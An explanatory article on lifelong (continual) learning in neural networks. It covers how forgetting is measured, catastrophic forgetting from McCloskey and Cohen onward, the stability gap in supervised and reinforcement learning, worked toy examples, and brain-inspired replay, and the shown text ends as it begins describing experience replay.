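# Why lifelong learning in artificial systems still falls short of biological flexibility, robustness and scalability

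## What lifelong learning is and how it is measured

Lifelong learning is learning from a stream of changing tasks or data while keeping useful earlier abilities. Researchers mostly use "continual learning" as a synonym. Animals from invertebrates to humans learn this way. Kudithipudi, Aguilar-Simon and colleagues (2022) note in their survey, *Biological underpinnings for lifelong learning machines*, that some learned responses survive metamorphosis, so a moth can keep what it learned as a caterpillar.

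Most artificial systems learn on a different schedule. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers inside it, its weights: about 15 million in a small robot controller, billions in a large one. To train it, engineers feed it examples, measure the error in its output, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this many thousands of times. The procedure is gradient descent, and for a single weight $w$ and error $L$ one step is

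$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Then, usually, training stops. In the standard practice that Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, describe, the weights change during a separate training phase and stay fixed once the system goes into use. This is true even of chatbots that seem to remember their users. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chatbot Claude keeps information from past chats in a separate database and looks it up when needed, while its weights stay as they were.

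Continual-learning research studies what happens when training continues. In the usual experiment, the network trains on a task stream, which supplies all the data for task 1, then all the data for task 2, and so on. A robot learns a policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) provides 130 simulated manipulation tasks for such experiments. The robot learns the tasks one after another with a single policy, and loses access to each task when it moves on to the next. In one suite of ten tasks, the objects and their positions stay the same and only the goal changes.

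Two simple training schemes serve as reference points. Sequential fine-tuning trains one model on each task in turn, with no protection against forgetting earlier ones. Joint training uses all the tasks together, so there is no task order. Liu and colleagues treat sequential fine-tuning as the lower bound on performance and joint training as the upper bound, although sequential fine-tuning did rather well on one of their measures.

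### A judgement from 2018

Parisi, Kemker and colleagues reviewed the field in *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks*, a 2018 preprint that became a journal article in 2019. They concluded that the models of the time were "still far from providing the flexibility, robustness, and scalability exhibited by biological systems".

Popular lifelong learning methods needed large amounts of labelled data from controlled environments. Researchers had tested many of them on little more than MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and scores generally dropped on harder material, such as photographs of 200 bird species. Researchers also had not agreed on which tests or metrics to use, which made methods hard to compare.

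However, this claim predates the large pretrained robot policies and the language-model agents of 2026, and it needs testing against them before anyone repeats it. It is also hard to test as it stands, because it doesn't quantify flexibility, robustness or scalability.

The six capabilities that Kudithipudi and colleagues want from a lifelong learning machine help here. They illustrate them with a robot arm that learns, among other jobs, to pack objects into boxes:

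- Transfer and adaptation: the arm reuses its packing skill on boxes and objects of other sizes, and adjusts quickly without going offline for retraining.
- Overcoming catastrophic forgetting: it can still do the job it learned before packing. Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of an earlier ability caused by later training.
- Exploiting task similarity: it splits packing into positioning, gripping and moving, and reuses whichever parts a new job shares.
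- Task-agnostic learning: nobody has to announce which job it now faces.
- Noise tolerance: it copes with clutter and distractions that were absent in training.
- Resource efficiency and sustainability: it keeps learning on limited memory and computing power, which is a problem for any system that stores all its past experience.

Kudithipudi and colleagues don't sort these under the three words from the 2018 review, but they sort without much forcing.

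Flexibility can be measured by how much practice a new task takes and whether earlier learning reduces that amount. It includes transfer, adaptation and exploiting similarities between tasks. An experimenter can count the examples or trials a learner needs to reach a given score, then compare that number with the count for a learner with no earlier training.

Tests of robustness measure how much of an old skill remains after later training, and how much of what remains survives a change in conditions. They cover forgetting, noise tolerance and the ability to work without a task label. A robot might open a drawer as reliably as ever in the kitchen where it trained but fail when someone moves the camera. A proper test therefore needs both in-domain scores, from conditions like those in training, and out-of-distribution scores, from conditions that differ.

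Scalability covers whether a learner keeps improving as tasks and experience accumulate, and how much storage and computation each further task requires. Resource efficiency belongs under scalability, and arguably so does task similarity, since a learner that shares parts between tasks should need to add less for its hundredth task than for its tenth.

### Stability and plasticity

All three questions involve a tension that neuroscientists and engineers call the stability–plasticity dilemma. A learner has to keep what it has learned (stability) while remaining able to learn more (plasticity). A network that stores every task in the same weights has to change those weights to learn, which can cause interference, meaning that an adjustment made for one task alters performance on another. Brains face a similar problem and mostly manage it. Parisi and colleagues point out that people forget gradually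 throughout their lives, but that new learning only rarely wipes out old knowledge.

Meinert and colleagues distinguish catastrophic forgetting, which is a failure of stability, from a slower failure of plasticity, in which changes left by earlier learning build up until the system learns new things badly. They also describe the stability gap, in which performance on old tasks drops sharply during the switch to a new one and then recovers.

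How much stability is desirable depends on how the world changes. Pisupati and Niv (2022), in *The challenges of lifelong learning in biological and artificial systems*, explain this with a shopper looking for cookies in a grocery store. If the store moves the cookies every so often and only their current place matters, the shopper can safely forget the old place and track the latest one. But if the cookies have moved temporarily because of construction in their aisle, the shopper needs to learn the new place without forgetting the old route, which will be useful again when the work ends.

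Protecting old learning can also do harm. Pisupati and Niv note that in fear experiments, an animal or person may again expect a threat long after the experimenter has removed it, because the old association remained intact. Most continual-learning tests are built on the assumption that all old learning should be kept, so they check every old task at the end and count any loss as a fault. This is reasonable for a household robot but not necessarily for every learner.

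### Reading a table of scores

The standard metrics all come from one table. After each task, the experimenter tests the model on the tasks so far and writes down the scores. Here is a made-up learner with three tasks, scored out of 100:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90 | | |
| After training on task 2 | 70 | 80 | |
| After training on task 3 | 50 | 80 | 85 |

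$R_{i,j}$ is the score on task $j$ after training on task $i$, and $T$ is the number of tasks. The final average is the mean of the bottom row, where $i = T$: (50 + 80 + 85) / 3 = 71.7.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined backward transfer (BWT) as the average change in an old task's score between the moment of learning it and the end of the stream:

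$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \left( R_{T,i} - R_{i,i} \right)$$

Task 1 went from 90 to 50, a change of −40, and Task 2 stayed at 80. So BWT is (−40 + 0) / 2 = −20. A negative value means forgetting, and a positive one means that later learning improved performance on the old tasks.

Robot researchers more often use the negative backward transfer (NBT) of Liu and colleagues, which flips the sign and averages the loss over every later checkpoint:

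$$\text{NBT} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \text{NBT}_i, \qquad \text{NBT}_i = \frac{1}{T-i} \sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \left( R_{i,i} - R_{j,i} \right)$$

Performance on task 1 was down 20 points after task 2 and 40 points after task 3, an average drop of 30. Performance on task 2 did not drop. Task 3 has no later checkpoint, so its term is zero divided by zero. Counting that term as zero gives an NBT of (30 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 10, while leaving task 3 out gives 15. With ten tasks, leaving out the last one would raise the result by only about a ninth.

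The same table therefore gives a BWT of −20 and an NBT of 10, and both are correct. BWT depends only on each task's score right after training on it and its final score. If task 1 had fallen to 20 after task 2 and then recovered to 50, BWT would still be −20, while NBT would rise to 18.3. Both metrics are averages, so a gain on one task can hide a loss on another. If the experimenter tests only at the end of each task, neither metric will reflect a stability gap that opens and closes during a task. Both also require someone to mark where one task ends and the next begins, whereas animals learn without such markers.

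Forward transfer, the help or harm that earlier learning gives to a new task, is messier, because at least three different measurements share the name. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato take the score on a task just before training on it and subtract the score of a randomly initialised network. That captures what the learner can do with no practice at all. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) has a version closer to the everyday meaning:

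$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{i=2}^{T} \left( R_{i,i} - R_i^{\text{ind}} \right)$$

where $R_i^{\text{ind}}$ is the score of a separate model trained only on task $i$. If such models scored 75 on task 2 and 88 on task 3, the learner in the table would have a forward transfer of (5 − 3) / 2 = 1, or roughly no benefit from experience.

Liu and colleagues average the success rate on the current task over eleven checkpoints during training. This measures how fast and how well the policy learns, but because it doesn't subtract the score of a learner trained from scratch, it is meaningful only in comparison with another method's score. Sequential fine-tuning, which was supposed to be the lower bound, scored highest on this measure in all four of their task suites. The methods designed to prevent forgetting made the robot learn new tasks more slowly or less well than fine-tuning did.

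### Why low forgetting can mean little

A learner that scored 40 on each of the three tasks, both when it learned them and at the end, would have a BWT and NBT of zero. It would beat the learner in the table on forgetting but perform worse on every task. Even on task 1, where the learner in the table lost 40 points, that learner still finishes ahead, 50 to 40. Freezing the weights also gives a perfect forgetting score, and Meinert and colleagues warn that an agent can look stable because it has stopped updating.

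A system can forget nothing and still have low accuracy. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 tasks, each consisting of digits rotated by a different angle. One comparison system gave every task its own small network, so forgetting was impossible and backward transfer (BWT) was zero. Its final accuracy after one pass through the data was 0.56. Their own method, which stores some old examples and blocks weight changes that would raise the error on them, reached 0.86.

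In the same experiment, the BWT of a single unprotected network worsened from −0.08 to −0.40 with five passes per task instead of one. The published averages imply that its accuracy on a task it had just learned rose from about 0.61 to about 0.81, so part of the extra forgetting occurred because the network had learned more to begin with. This doesn't explain all of it, because final accuracy also fell, from 0.53 to 0.43. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato recommended using backward and forward transfer to choose between models with similar final accuracy, which seems the right use for them.

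Liu and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, on robot tasks. On the suite where only the goal changes, EWC forgot less than sequential fine-tuning (an NBT of 0.48 against 0.82) but also learned less (a learning score of 0.32 against 0.77). It did worse on a combined measure that averages learning and later retention, scoring 0.06 against 0.22.

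Measuring forgetting alone can still mislead with larger models. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Huihan Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy called Pi0 on streams of LIBERO tasks, mixing in stored examples of earlier tasks. Starting from pretrained weights, the policy had an average NBT of −0.032 and a success rate of 0.863. Starting from random weights, it had a slightly better NBT of −0.039 but a success rate of only 0.655.

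Huihan Liu and colleagues attribute this kind of low forgetting to a failure to learn new tasks. That is probably not the full explanation, because a far smaller policy, also without robot pretraining, learned about as well (0.678) but forgot much more (NBT of 0.191). The group's tests of smaller Pi0 variants suggest that a larger network by itself reduces forgetting.

A fall from 90% to zero adds 0.90 to NBT and a fall from 40% to zero adds only 0.40, though both skills are completely gone. A proposed correction divides each loss by the score at the time of learning, so total forgetting counts as 1 in both cases. For task 1 in the worked table, an average loss of 30 from a starting score of 90 becomes one third. But a skill that worked 4% of the time and then vanished also counts as 1, and tasks that the policy never learned drop out of the calculation.

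Forgetting scores should therefore be reported with learning scores. Huihan Liu and colleagues also plot the success rate summed over all tasks as training proceeds. This total climbs steadily for the pretrained versions of Pi0, while the version trained from scratch often lags. Such a measure is closer to what Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) think the field should care about. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, they argue that continual learning is fundamentally about becoming more competent as the world changes, and that work on language models has focused too narrowly on managing context and limiting forgetting.

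## Why training on a new task erases an old one

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published the experiment that made catastrophic forgetting a known problem. They taught a small neural network to add single digits, first with the sums that include a one, then with the sums that include a two. As the network learned the second set, it forgot the first. The same network could learn all the sums when they came in mixed order.

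### Ones, then twos

The network in Hetherington and Seidenberg's *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (1989) had 28 input units, 50 hidden units in the middle and 24 output units. ("Connectionist" was the usual word for neural-network models of the mind.) Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on their connections, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. Three neighbouring units stood for each digit, and nearby digits overlapped, so 3 and 4 shared two units and 3 and 5 shared one.

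McCloskey and Cohen trained the network on the ones until it made no errors, then trained it on the twos while still testing it on the ones. Its score on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos, and to 30% after a second. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the score dropped to 20% within five passes, 1% after ten, and zero by the fifteenth.

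McCloskey and Cohen also tested their network on a task that psychologists had already given to people. In 1959, Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers forgot the first list fairly gradually, while the network forgot its version of that list abruptly.

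Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the arithmetic network and ran it five times. They counted an answer as correct if the output was closer to the right answer's pattern than to any other answer's. After one pass through the twos, the network got an average of 8.6 of the 16 ones problems right, and after five passes only 2.8. This replicated the original result, but they doubted that it revealed much about people, because schools mix old arithmetic problems into practice on new ones.

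They therefore tried a more school-like schedule with five stages, gradually adding new sums and dropping old ones. In the fifth stage, they removed sums involving 1 entirely. After 35 passes without those sums, and 2,730 trials on others, the network still got 91% of them right.

Hetherington and Seidenberg also argued that the original test overstated the loss. When the ones came back into training after 40 passes on the twos, the network's score on them rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five. But the retraining set also contained sums with a three, which the network had never seen, and for the first five passes it did about as well on those. It did better on the ones only when Hetherington and Seidenberg looked at the first 25 passes together. Some of the quick recovery was probably old memory, but much of it must have come from something the network had learned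 about addition in general. When robot policies quickly regain skills they seem to have lost, it is similarly unclear how much of the recovery comes from memory of those skills.

Relearning speed can also be measured in animals. In one experiment described in French's review, rats learned to expect food 40 seconds into a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. Switching back to 40 seconds took them as long as switching to 8 had. Other rats, which had first learned both delays together, could later switch between them quickly. French suggests that learning the delays in sequence may have erased the first one, much as in a network. That seems possible, though rats that still remembered the 40-second delay might also have been slow to expect it again.

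### Recognising what was studied

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested networks on another standard memory task, in which the learner studies items in sequence and must later tell them apart from items it has not seen. Ratcliff used encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their input as output. A close copy of a pattern can therefore indicate that the network has already been trained on it.

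The networks failed in two ways. They rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. Further learning also did not reliably improve their ability to tell studied items from new ones, and sometimes made it worse. French's review gives a likely reason for the second failure, drawn from a 1995 analysis by Sharkey and Sharkey. A network that has learned to copy enough patterns may become able to copy any pattern, which would make every input look familiar. Sharkey and Sharkey called this catastrophic remembering. Such a network would still pass a test that only checks whether old items produce the right output.

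Ratcliff tried several repairs, including a network that started with some material already learned and one that received information about context, but none solved the problems. Hetherington and Seidenberg, who had seen an early version of this work, thought it a more serious challenge than the work on arithmetic, because Ratcliff had tried to match a large body of human data. They also pointed out that recognition experiments are unusual because the items are simple and unrelated, come in strict sequence, and go by too fast for much rehearsal.

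### Overlapping representations

An input to a network produces a pattern of activation across the hidden units, which is the network's internal representation of that input. In a distributed representation, each pattern involves many units, each of which also takes part in many other patterns.

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, argued that catastrophic forgetting follows directly from overlap between the activity patterns that represent different items. A look-up table avoids overlap by storing every item in its own slot, so new entries never disturb old ones, but it can't generalize to items it doesn't contain. A fully distributed network generalizes well because similar inputs share units, but this sharing also makes it forget badly.

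French measured the overlap of two patterns by taking the smaller of the two activations at each hidden unit and averaging. For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), that gives

$$\frac{0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1}{4} = 0.3$$

To reduce it, he added a step to training that he called activation sharpening. For each input, the most active hidden units become slightly more active and all the others slightly less:

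$$a \leftarrow a + \alpha(1 - a) \ \text{(most active units)}, \qquad a \leftarrow a - \alpha a \ \text{(the rest)}$$

where $a$ is a unit's activation and $\alpha$ was 0.2. The weights between the input and the hidden layer then change to make the sharpened pattern more likely next time. After enough training, one or two units carry most of each representation. This helps because gradient descent barely changes the weights leading out of a unit that is almost silent, so a new item mostly alters the weights of its own few active units.

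French trained a network with eight hidden units on eleven associations, added a twelfth, and counted the training cycles it needed to relearn one of the original eleven. With ordinary training, relearning took an average of 330 cycles over 20 runs. Sharpening one unit per pattern reduced that to 81, and sharpening two reduced it to 53. The number rose to 175 with three units and 326 with four, which eliminated nearly all the benefit. Overlap rose and fell in roughly the same way.

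The experiment supports French's account, but it used a tiny network and measured how quickly the network relearned an association, not whether the network had retained it. French expected sharpening to somewhat reduce the ability to generalize, and he reported in his 1999 review that later work on sparse representations found this effect. He also reported that sharpening worked only when there were not too many patterns to learn.

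*The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks* (Murre, 1992) describes an analysis of Ratcliff's first simulations that traced nearly all the interference to overlap between hidden patterns. Training had produced distinct hidden patterns for items learned together in one list, but the patterns for different lists were almost unrelated, so they overlapped by chance. Roughly half of the hidden units are active for any given input, and as few as two shared active units can be enough to erase an old item almost completely.

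Hetherington and Seidenberg took a network that had learned to pronounce 2,897 English words and gave it 20 extra trials on "pint". Its error on "tint" went up, because the two words share three letters but not a vowel sound. Two extra trials on "tint" then brought that error below where it had started.

### A network with two weights

The arithmetic network had 2,600 connections, too many to follow by hand. A network with two weights and no hidden layer can forget in the same way. Its output is $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and its error on an example with target $t$ is half the squared difference:

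$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - t)^2$$

The half is there to cancel the 2 that appears when differentiating. One step of gradient descent is then

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(y - t)\,x$$

so each weight changes in proportion to the error and to its own input.

Task A has one example, in which the input (1, 1) should produce the output 1. Training starts with both weights at zero. The two inputs are equal, so both weights rise by the same amount and stop at (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 1.

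Task B also has one example: for the input (1, 0), the output should be 0. With the weights at (0.5, 0.5), the output is 0.5. The second input is zero, so training on B can change only the first weight, and the weights end at (0, 0.5). The output for B is now correct, but the output for A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

The amount of damage can be calculated for each step. An update on B changes A's output by

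$$\Delta y_A = -\eta\,(y_B - t_B)\,(x_A \cdot x_B)$$

where $x_A \cdot x_B$ is the dot product of the two inputs: multiply them position by position and add up the results. Here it is 1×1 + 1×0 = 1, so A's output moves whenever B has an error to correct. If B's input were (1, −1) instead, the dot product would be 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0, and no amount of training on B would affect A. Give that input a target of 1, for example, and training moves the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0). Both weights have changed a great deal, and A's output is still exactly 1.

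In a network with a hidden layer, the same formula holds for the output weights, with hidden activations in place of inputs. This is the mathematical core of French's argument, although his overlap score is not quite a dot product.

The formula also shows why removing all overlap is a poor solution. If A's output were still too low and an update on B raised it, the overlap would help A. This is how practice on one task transfers to another. A learner with no overlap between tasks would be perfectly robust to new training, but it couldn't use past experience on new tasks, so it would lose much of the flexibility that continual learning is supposed to provide.

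### Which explanation does the work

People often explain catastrophic forgetting by saying that the tasks share weights, that their representations overlap, that the old data are no longer available, or that the network has run out of capacity. These are separate claims, and we can use the two-weight network to distinguish them.

The model has enough capacity for both tasks, since the weights (0, 1) give an output of 1 for A and 0 for B, but training did not reach them. Adding a task C, in which the input (0, 1) should give 0, would create a real shortage of capacity. B requires the first weight to be zero, C requires the second to be zero, and A requires the two to sum to 1, so no weights satisfy all three. Training on all three together settles on (1/3, 1/3), which gives 2/3 for A instead of 1. Changing the task order or storing old examples cannot fix this.

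French pointed out in 1991 that a single new item can destroy everything a network has learned long before the network is full. McCloskey and Cohen's network had enough capacity, since it could learn all the sums in mixed order. Hetherington and Seidenberg found much the same forgetting with 13, 25 and 50 hidden units. When Murre increased the number of hidden units from 5 to 20, recall got slightly worse, if anything. Murre's explanation is that half the units are active for every pattern, so patterns have more units in common in a larger layer.

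These results come from very small networks trained from scratch, and the effect of size may not hold for large pretrained ones. In the tests of the robot policy Pi0, larger versions seemed to forget less. But adding units can reduce interference even when a lack of capacity didn't cause it.

This kind of forgetting requires shared weights, because training on a new task can damage an old one only by changing weights the old one uses. But sharing weights doesn't always cause forgetting, as the input (1, −1) showed. *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer* (Ruiz-Garcia, 2021) returned to the 1989 setting with a network whose architecture allows it to learn the procedure for adding binary numbers. The network did not forget the first group of sums while learning the second. When it trained on random sums one at a time, its answers to sums it had never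 seen improved during training. Once the network is learning a single procedure for all sums, each new sum is also practice for the old ones. However, this result depends on choosing an architecture that suits addition, and nobody knows an equivalent architecture for tasks such as folding laundry.

Pretraining can have a similar effect and requires less foresight. French's 1999 review describes work by McRae and Hetherington in which a network was first trained on a random sample of items from a highly structured domain. When the network then learned further items in sequence, catastrophic interference disappeared. The usual interpretation is that the network had already learned the domain's regularities from the sample, so new items resembled old ones and required few changes. An unstructured list of random pairs has no such regularities, so pretraining on it would not help in this way.

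French's review also considers the shape of the error surface, meaning how the error varies with the weights. If the surface has "weight cliffs", where a small change in the weights causes a large rise in error, then even modest new learning could ruin performance on an old task. French cites an experiment by Kolen and Pollack in which very small changes to a tiny network's starting weights had huge effects on how long training took. The experiment shows that training is sensitive to the starting weights, but it is weaker evidence about forgetting because it measured training time rather than error on an earlier task.

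The two-weight network also forgets because A's example is missing while it trains on B, so the training error does not reflect the drift in A's output. If it trained on A's example as well, it would eventually reach (0, 1). Murre's simulations suggest that the choice of old examples matters. He trained networks to reproduce ten random patterns, introduced one at a time. Networks that never returned to a pattern after learning it finished with worse recall than before any training. Rehearsing only the most recent patterns helped little: a window of four was hardly better than training in two separate blocks. Rehearsing the same number of patterns, picked at random from everything learned so far, removed most of the interference. Experience replay, which mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into training, rests on this idea.

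### Forgetting with the old data still there

A network often loses an old skill, at least briefly, even when it has kept all its old data, so missing data doesn't fully explain forgetting.

De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2023), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks throughout training rather than only when each task ended. On seven benchmarks, several of the best continual-learning methods lost a lot of performance on old tasks just after a new one began, and often recovered it later. This drop, called the stability gap, was larger when successive tasks were less alike.

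Many of those methods estimate the joint loss, the total error over all tasks so far, either by using only a sample of the old data or, like EWC, by replacing the data with a penalty on weight changes. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2024) found that the gap remained even when the network had all the old data, so that no estimate was needed. They concluded that a better approximation of the joint loss will not remove the gap alone, and that researchers also need to change how the network moves towards a solution.

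Others have found the stability gap in more settings. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) lists continued pretraining of large language models among them, as well as a case in which all the "tasks" were drawn from the same distribution. The second is surprising because the network's task never really changes. Dissimilar tasks make the gap worse, but evidently it can occur without them.

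The arithmetic study also gives an early example. When Hetherington and Seidenberg added the twos in the second stage of their school-like schedule, performance on the ones dipped, even though the network was still training on them, and recovered after a few passes. The same thing happened at the next two stages. Hetherington and Seidenberg reasonably took this as good news because the dips were small and temporary.

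### The 2026 test with reinforcement learning

Most of this work used image classifiers trained on a fixed set of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, so its own behaviour determines what data it gets. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) tests whether the stability gap also occurs in this setting.

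The experiments used two simple simulated control problems. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. InvertedPendulum is similar, but the agent also chooses how hard to push. In both, the agent receives four numbers describing the state of the cart and pole.

Pusch and colleagues created three tasks from each problem by multiplying those four numbers by a different random orthogonal matrix for each task. This rotates the numbers, and may mirror them, without losing information. The agent receives the transformed numbers and a three-digit label for the current task, such as (1, 0, 0) for the first. The physics, actions and rewards are identical in all three tasks, and only the description given to the agent changes.

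The study compared four learning algorithms. DQN (deep Q-network) estimates how much reward each available action will bring and picks the best. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) and SAC (soft actor-critic) also estimate reward, but train a separate policy network to choose actions. SAC also encourages variety in the agent's actions, and SAC-D is a version of it for problems with a fixed list of actions. DQN and SAC-D learned CartPole, while DDPG and SAC learned InvertedPendulum. All four could learn the three tasks together but forgot catastrophically when fine-tuned on them one after another.

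In the main experiment, the agents kept practising every earlier task when a new one began, and each update drew equally on all the tasks so far. During the third task, two thirds of the training data therefore came from old tasks. Pusch and colleagues tested the agents on every task every 15 steps for the first 30,000 steps after a switch, and every 250 steps after that. They tuned the learning rates on ten random seeds (independent runs with different starting weights and matrices) and ran the experiment on 50 new seeds.

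All four algorithms' performance on an earlier task dropped sharply after at least one of the two switches, then recovered partially or completely. Pusch and colleagues show the drops as curves and do not give a single number for their size.

The researchers' own procedure might have caused the drop. At each switch they had emptied the stores of past experience, refilled them with 1,000 new steps from each task, and reset the optimizer, the part of the program that decides the size of each weight change. The drop persisted when they kept both the stores and the optimizer's settings. It also persisted when they reset the settings for exploration, and when they averaged only the middle half of the runs so that a few very bad runs could not dominate the result.

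They then asked whether the drop was avoidable. They took the weights from the end of task 1 and the end of task 2, and tested the agent on task 1 at points along the straight line between them. They did the same between the ends of tasks 2 and 3. For SAC and SAC-D, performance along these lines stayed, on average, close to its level at the ends, even though it had dropped sharply during training. Training had therefore missed a path that largely avoided the drop. For DQN and DDPG, performance fell along the straight line too. The drop during training was deeper than the drop along the line in DDPG, but not in DQN. A curved path may avoid the drop in those two, but testing only straight lines can't show whether one exists.

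The setting is limited to three tasks, small networks, and a change that affects only the description of the state, whereas real tasks also differ in their physics and goals. Still, all the old data were available, so a lack of data can't explain the drop. This matters for a robot that keeps working while it learns, because it might be reliable before and after learning a new job but unsafe for an hour in between.

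### The same dip with two weights

The two-weight network reproduces the dip. Start from (0.5, 0.5), where A is solved, and train on A and B together, adding their errors and using a learning rate of 0.5:

| Step | Weights | A's output (target 1) | B's output (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | (0.25, 0.625) | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 3 | (0.188, 0.688) | 0.875 | 0.188 |
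| 4 | (0.156, 0.75) | 0.906 | 0.156 |

A's output then climbs back towards 1 as the weights approach (0, 1).

The cause is visible in the first step. A is already correct, so its error is zero and it contributes nothing to the update. The first step of joint training is therefore identical to the first step of training on B alone. A's example affects the updates only once A has got worse. This first step still halves the total error, from 0.125 to 0.0625, so gradient descent is working as intended.

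Smaller steps make the dip shallower but do not eliminate it. Even in the limit of infinitely small steps, A's output falls to about 0.86 before recovering.

Yet the straight line from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1) would have avoided the dip. The two weights always sum to 1 along it, so A's output never changes, while B's output falls steadily to zero. Pusch and colleagues found their lines only after training, when they knew where the weights had ended up. In the toy network, removing the part of each update for B that lies along A's input keeps the weights on the line, and this doesn't require knowing where the line ends. The first update then moves the weights to (0.375, 0.625), and A's output stays at 1.

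Lopez-Paz and Ranzato apply a similar idea to real networks by blocking weight changes that would raise the error on stored examples. A change that is safe for those examples may still harm performance on the rest of the old task, and a direction that is safe for a small step may not be safe for a large one. De Lange and colleagues analysed what causes the gap and found consistent results for ordinary replay and for penalties on weight changes, but left open questions about replay methods that impose constraints of this kind.

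## How brains protect old memories, and the algorithms modelled on them

Many memories share the same synapses, the connections between neurons, so brains also suffer from interference to some extent. Kudithipudi and colleagues note that storing new memories can disrupt existing ones, and that this forgetting can become very fast when synapses have limited precision. Over long periods, biological synapses seem to hold their strength with at most four or five bits of precision. That allows up to 32 levels, far fewer than a weight in an artificial network can usually take. Neuroscientists have several explanations for why brains still keep most of what they need, and engineers have turned some of them into algorithms.

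### A fast memory that trains a slow one

Surgeons removed large parts of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobes, from both sides of the brain of a patient known as HM. Afterwards HM had great trouble remembering new events and had lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation. Older memories and general intelligence seemed intact.

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, explained this pattern with what is now called complementary learning systems theory. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, handles most perception and thought, and its synapses change only slightly with each experience. The hippocampus quickly stores a compressed version of the same experience. During recall, rest or sleep, the hippocampus reactivates the stored pattern, which reinstates the original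 activity in the neocortex and changes its synapses a little more. After enough rounds, the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus. This can take a long time, because in some severe cases people with hippocampal damage have lost memories going back 15 years or more.

In three studies of rats and monkeys, animals did better on memory tests when the hippocampus was damaged longer after the experience. In two of these studies, rats that lost the hippocampus within a day performed at chance, while rats that lost it later did much better. Something outside the hippocampus had apparently grown stronger in the meantime. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the brain makes two copies of each memory at the start and the copy in the hippocampus fades faster. If that were true, the other copy would also only weaken with time, and animals would never do better when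 the damage came later.

McClelland and his co-authors used artificial networks to explain why the neocortex learns slowly. They repeated a simulation by David Rumelhart in which a network learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly. The facts were presented in mixed order over 500 passes, and each one changed the weights only slightly. Changes that suited many facts added up, while others cancelled out, and the network gradually formed similar internal representations for similar things. Such representations let a learner apply what it knows about birds to a bird it has just encountered. Large, fast changes for a single fact would instead reflect the peculiarities of that fact. On this theory, slow learning in the neocortex makes generalization possible, and the hippocampus compensates for the slowness.

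The lesion studies are causal evidence that the hippocampus matters for recent memories. The evidence for replay was weaker in 1995. Wilson and McNaughton had recorded 50 to 100 hippocampal neurons at once in rats. Neurons that were active together while a rat explored were also active together when it later slept somewhere else, but not during sleep before it explored. However, McClelland and colleagues admitted there was little direct evidence that the hippocampus reinstates patterns in the neocortex. Researchers have since observed replay in both regions at the same time, according to Kudithipudi and colleagues, though this evidence is still correlational.

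*Sleep microstructure organizes memory replay* (2025) found that the sleeping brain partly separates the replay of old and new memories in time. Theorists had suggested that it avoids interference by mixing them at random. During non-REM sleep, the animals mostly replayed recent experiences while their pupils were contracted, and tended to replay older memories while their pupils were dilated. When the researchers disrupted the bursts of hippocampal activity that carry replay during the contracted periods, the animals recalled recent experiences less well. The same disruption during the dilated periods had no effect on behaviour.

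Replay seems to help animals keep recent memories. The algorithm based on this idea replays old examples to protect old skills, but this experiment found no behavioural sign that replay of older memories has that effect in animals. The protection may be too slow to show up in such a test.

The theory also fits some kinds of memory better than others. People with hippocampal damage can still gradually learn skills, such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror. Hippocampal replay is therefore a rather loose analogy for a robot learning to grip and place objects.

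### How experience replay works

Experience replay is simple to write down:

1. While training on a task, save some examples, each with its correct output, in a store called a buffer.
2. When the next task begins, build every training batch partly from new data and partly from the buffer.
3. Calculate the error over the whole batch and adjust the weights.
4. At the end of the task, add some of its examples to the buffer, and discard others if it is full.

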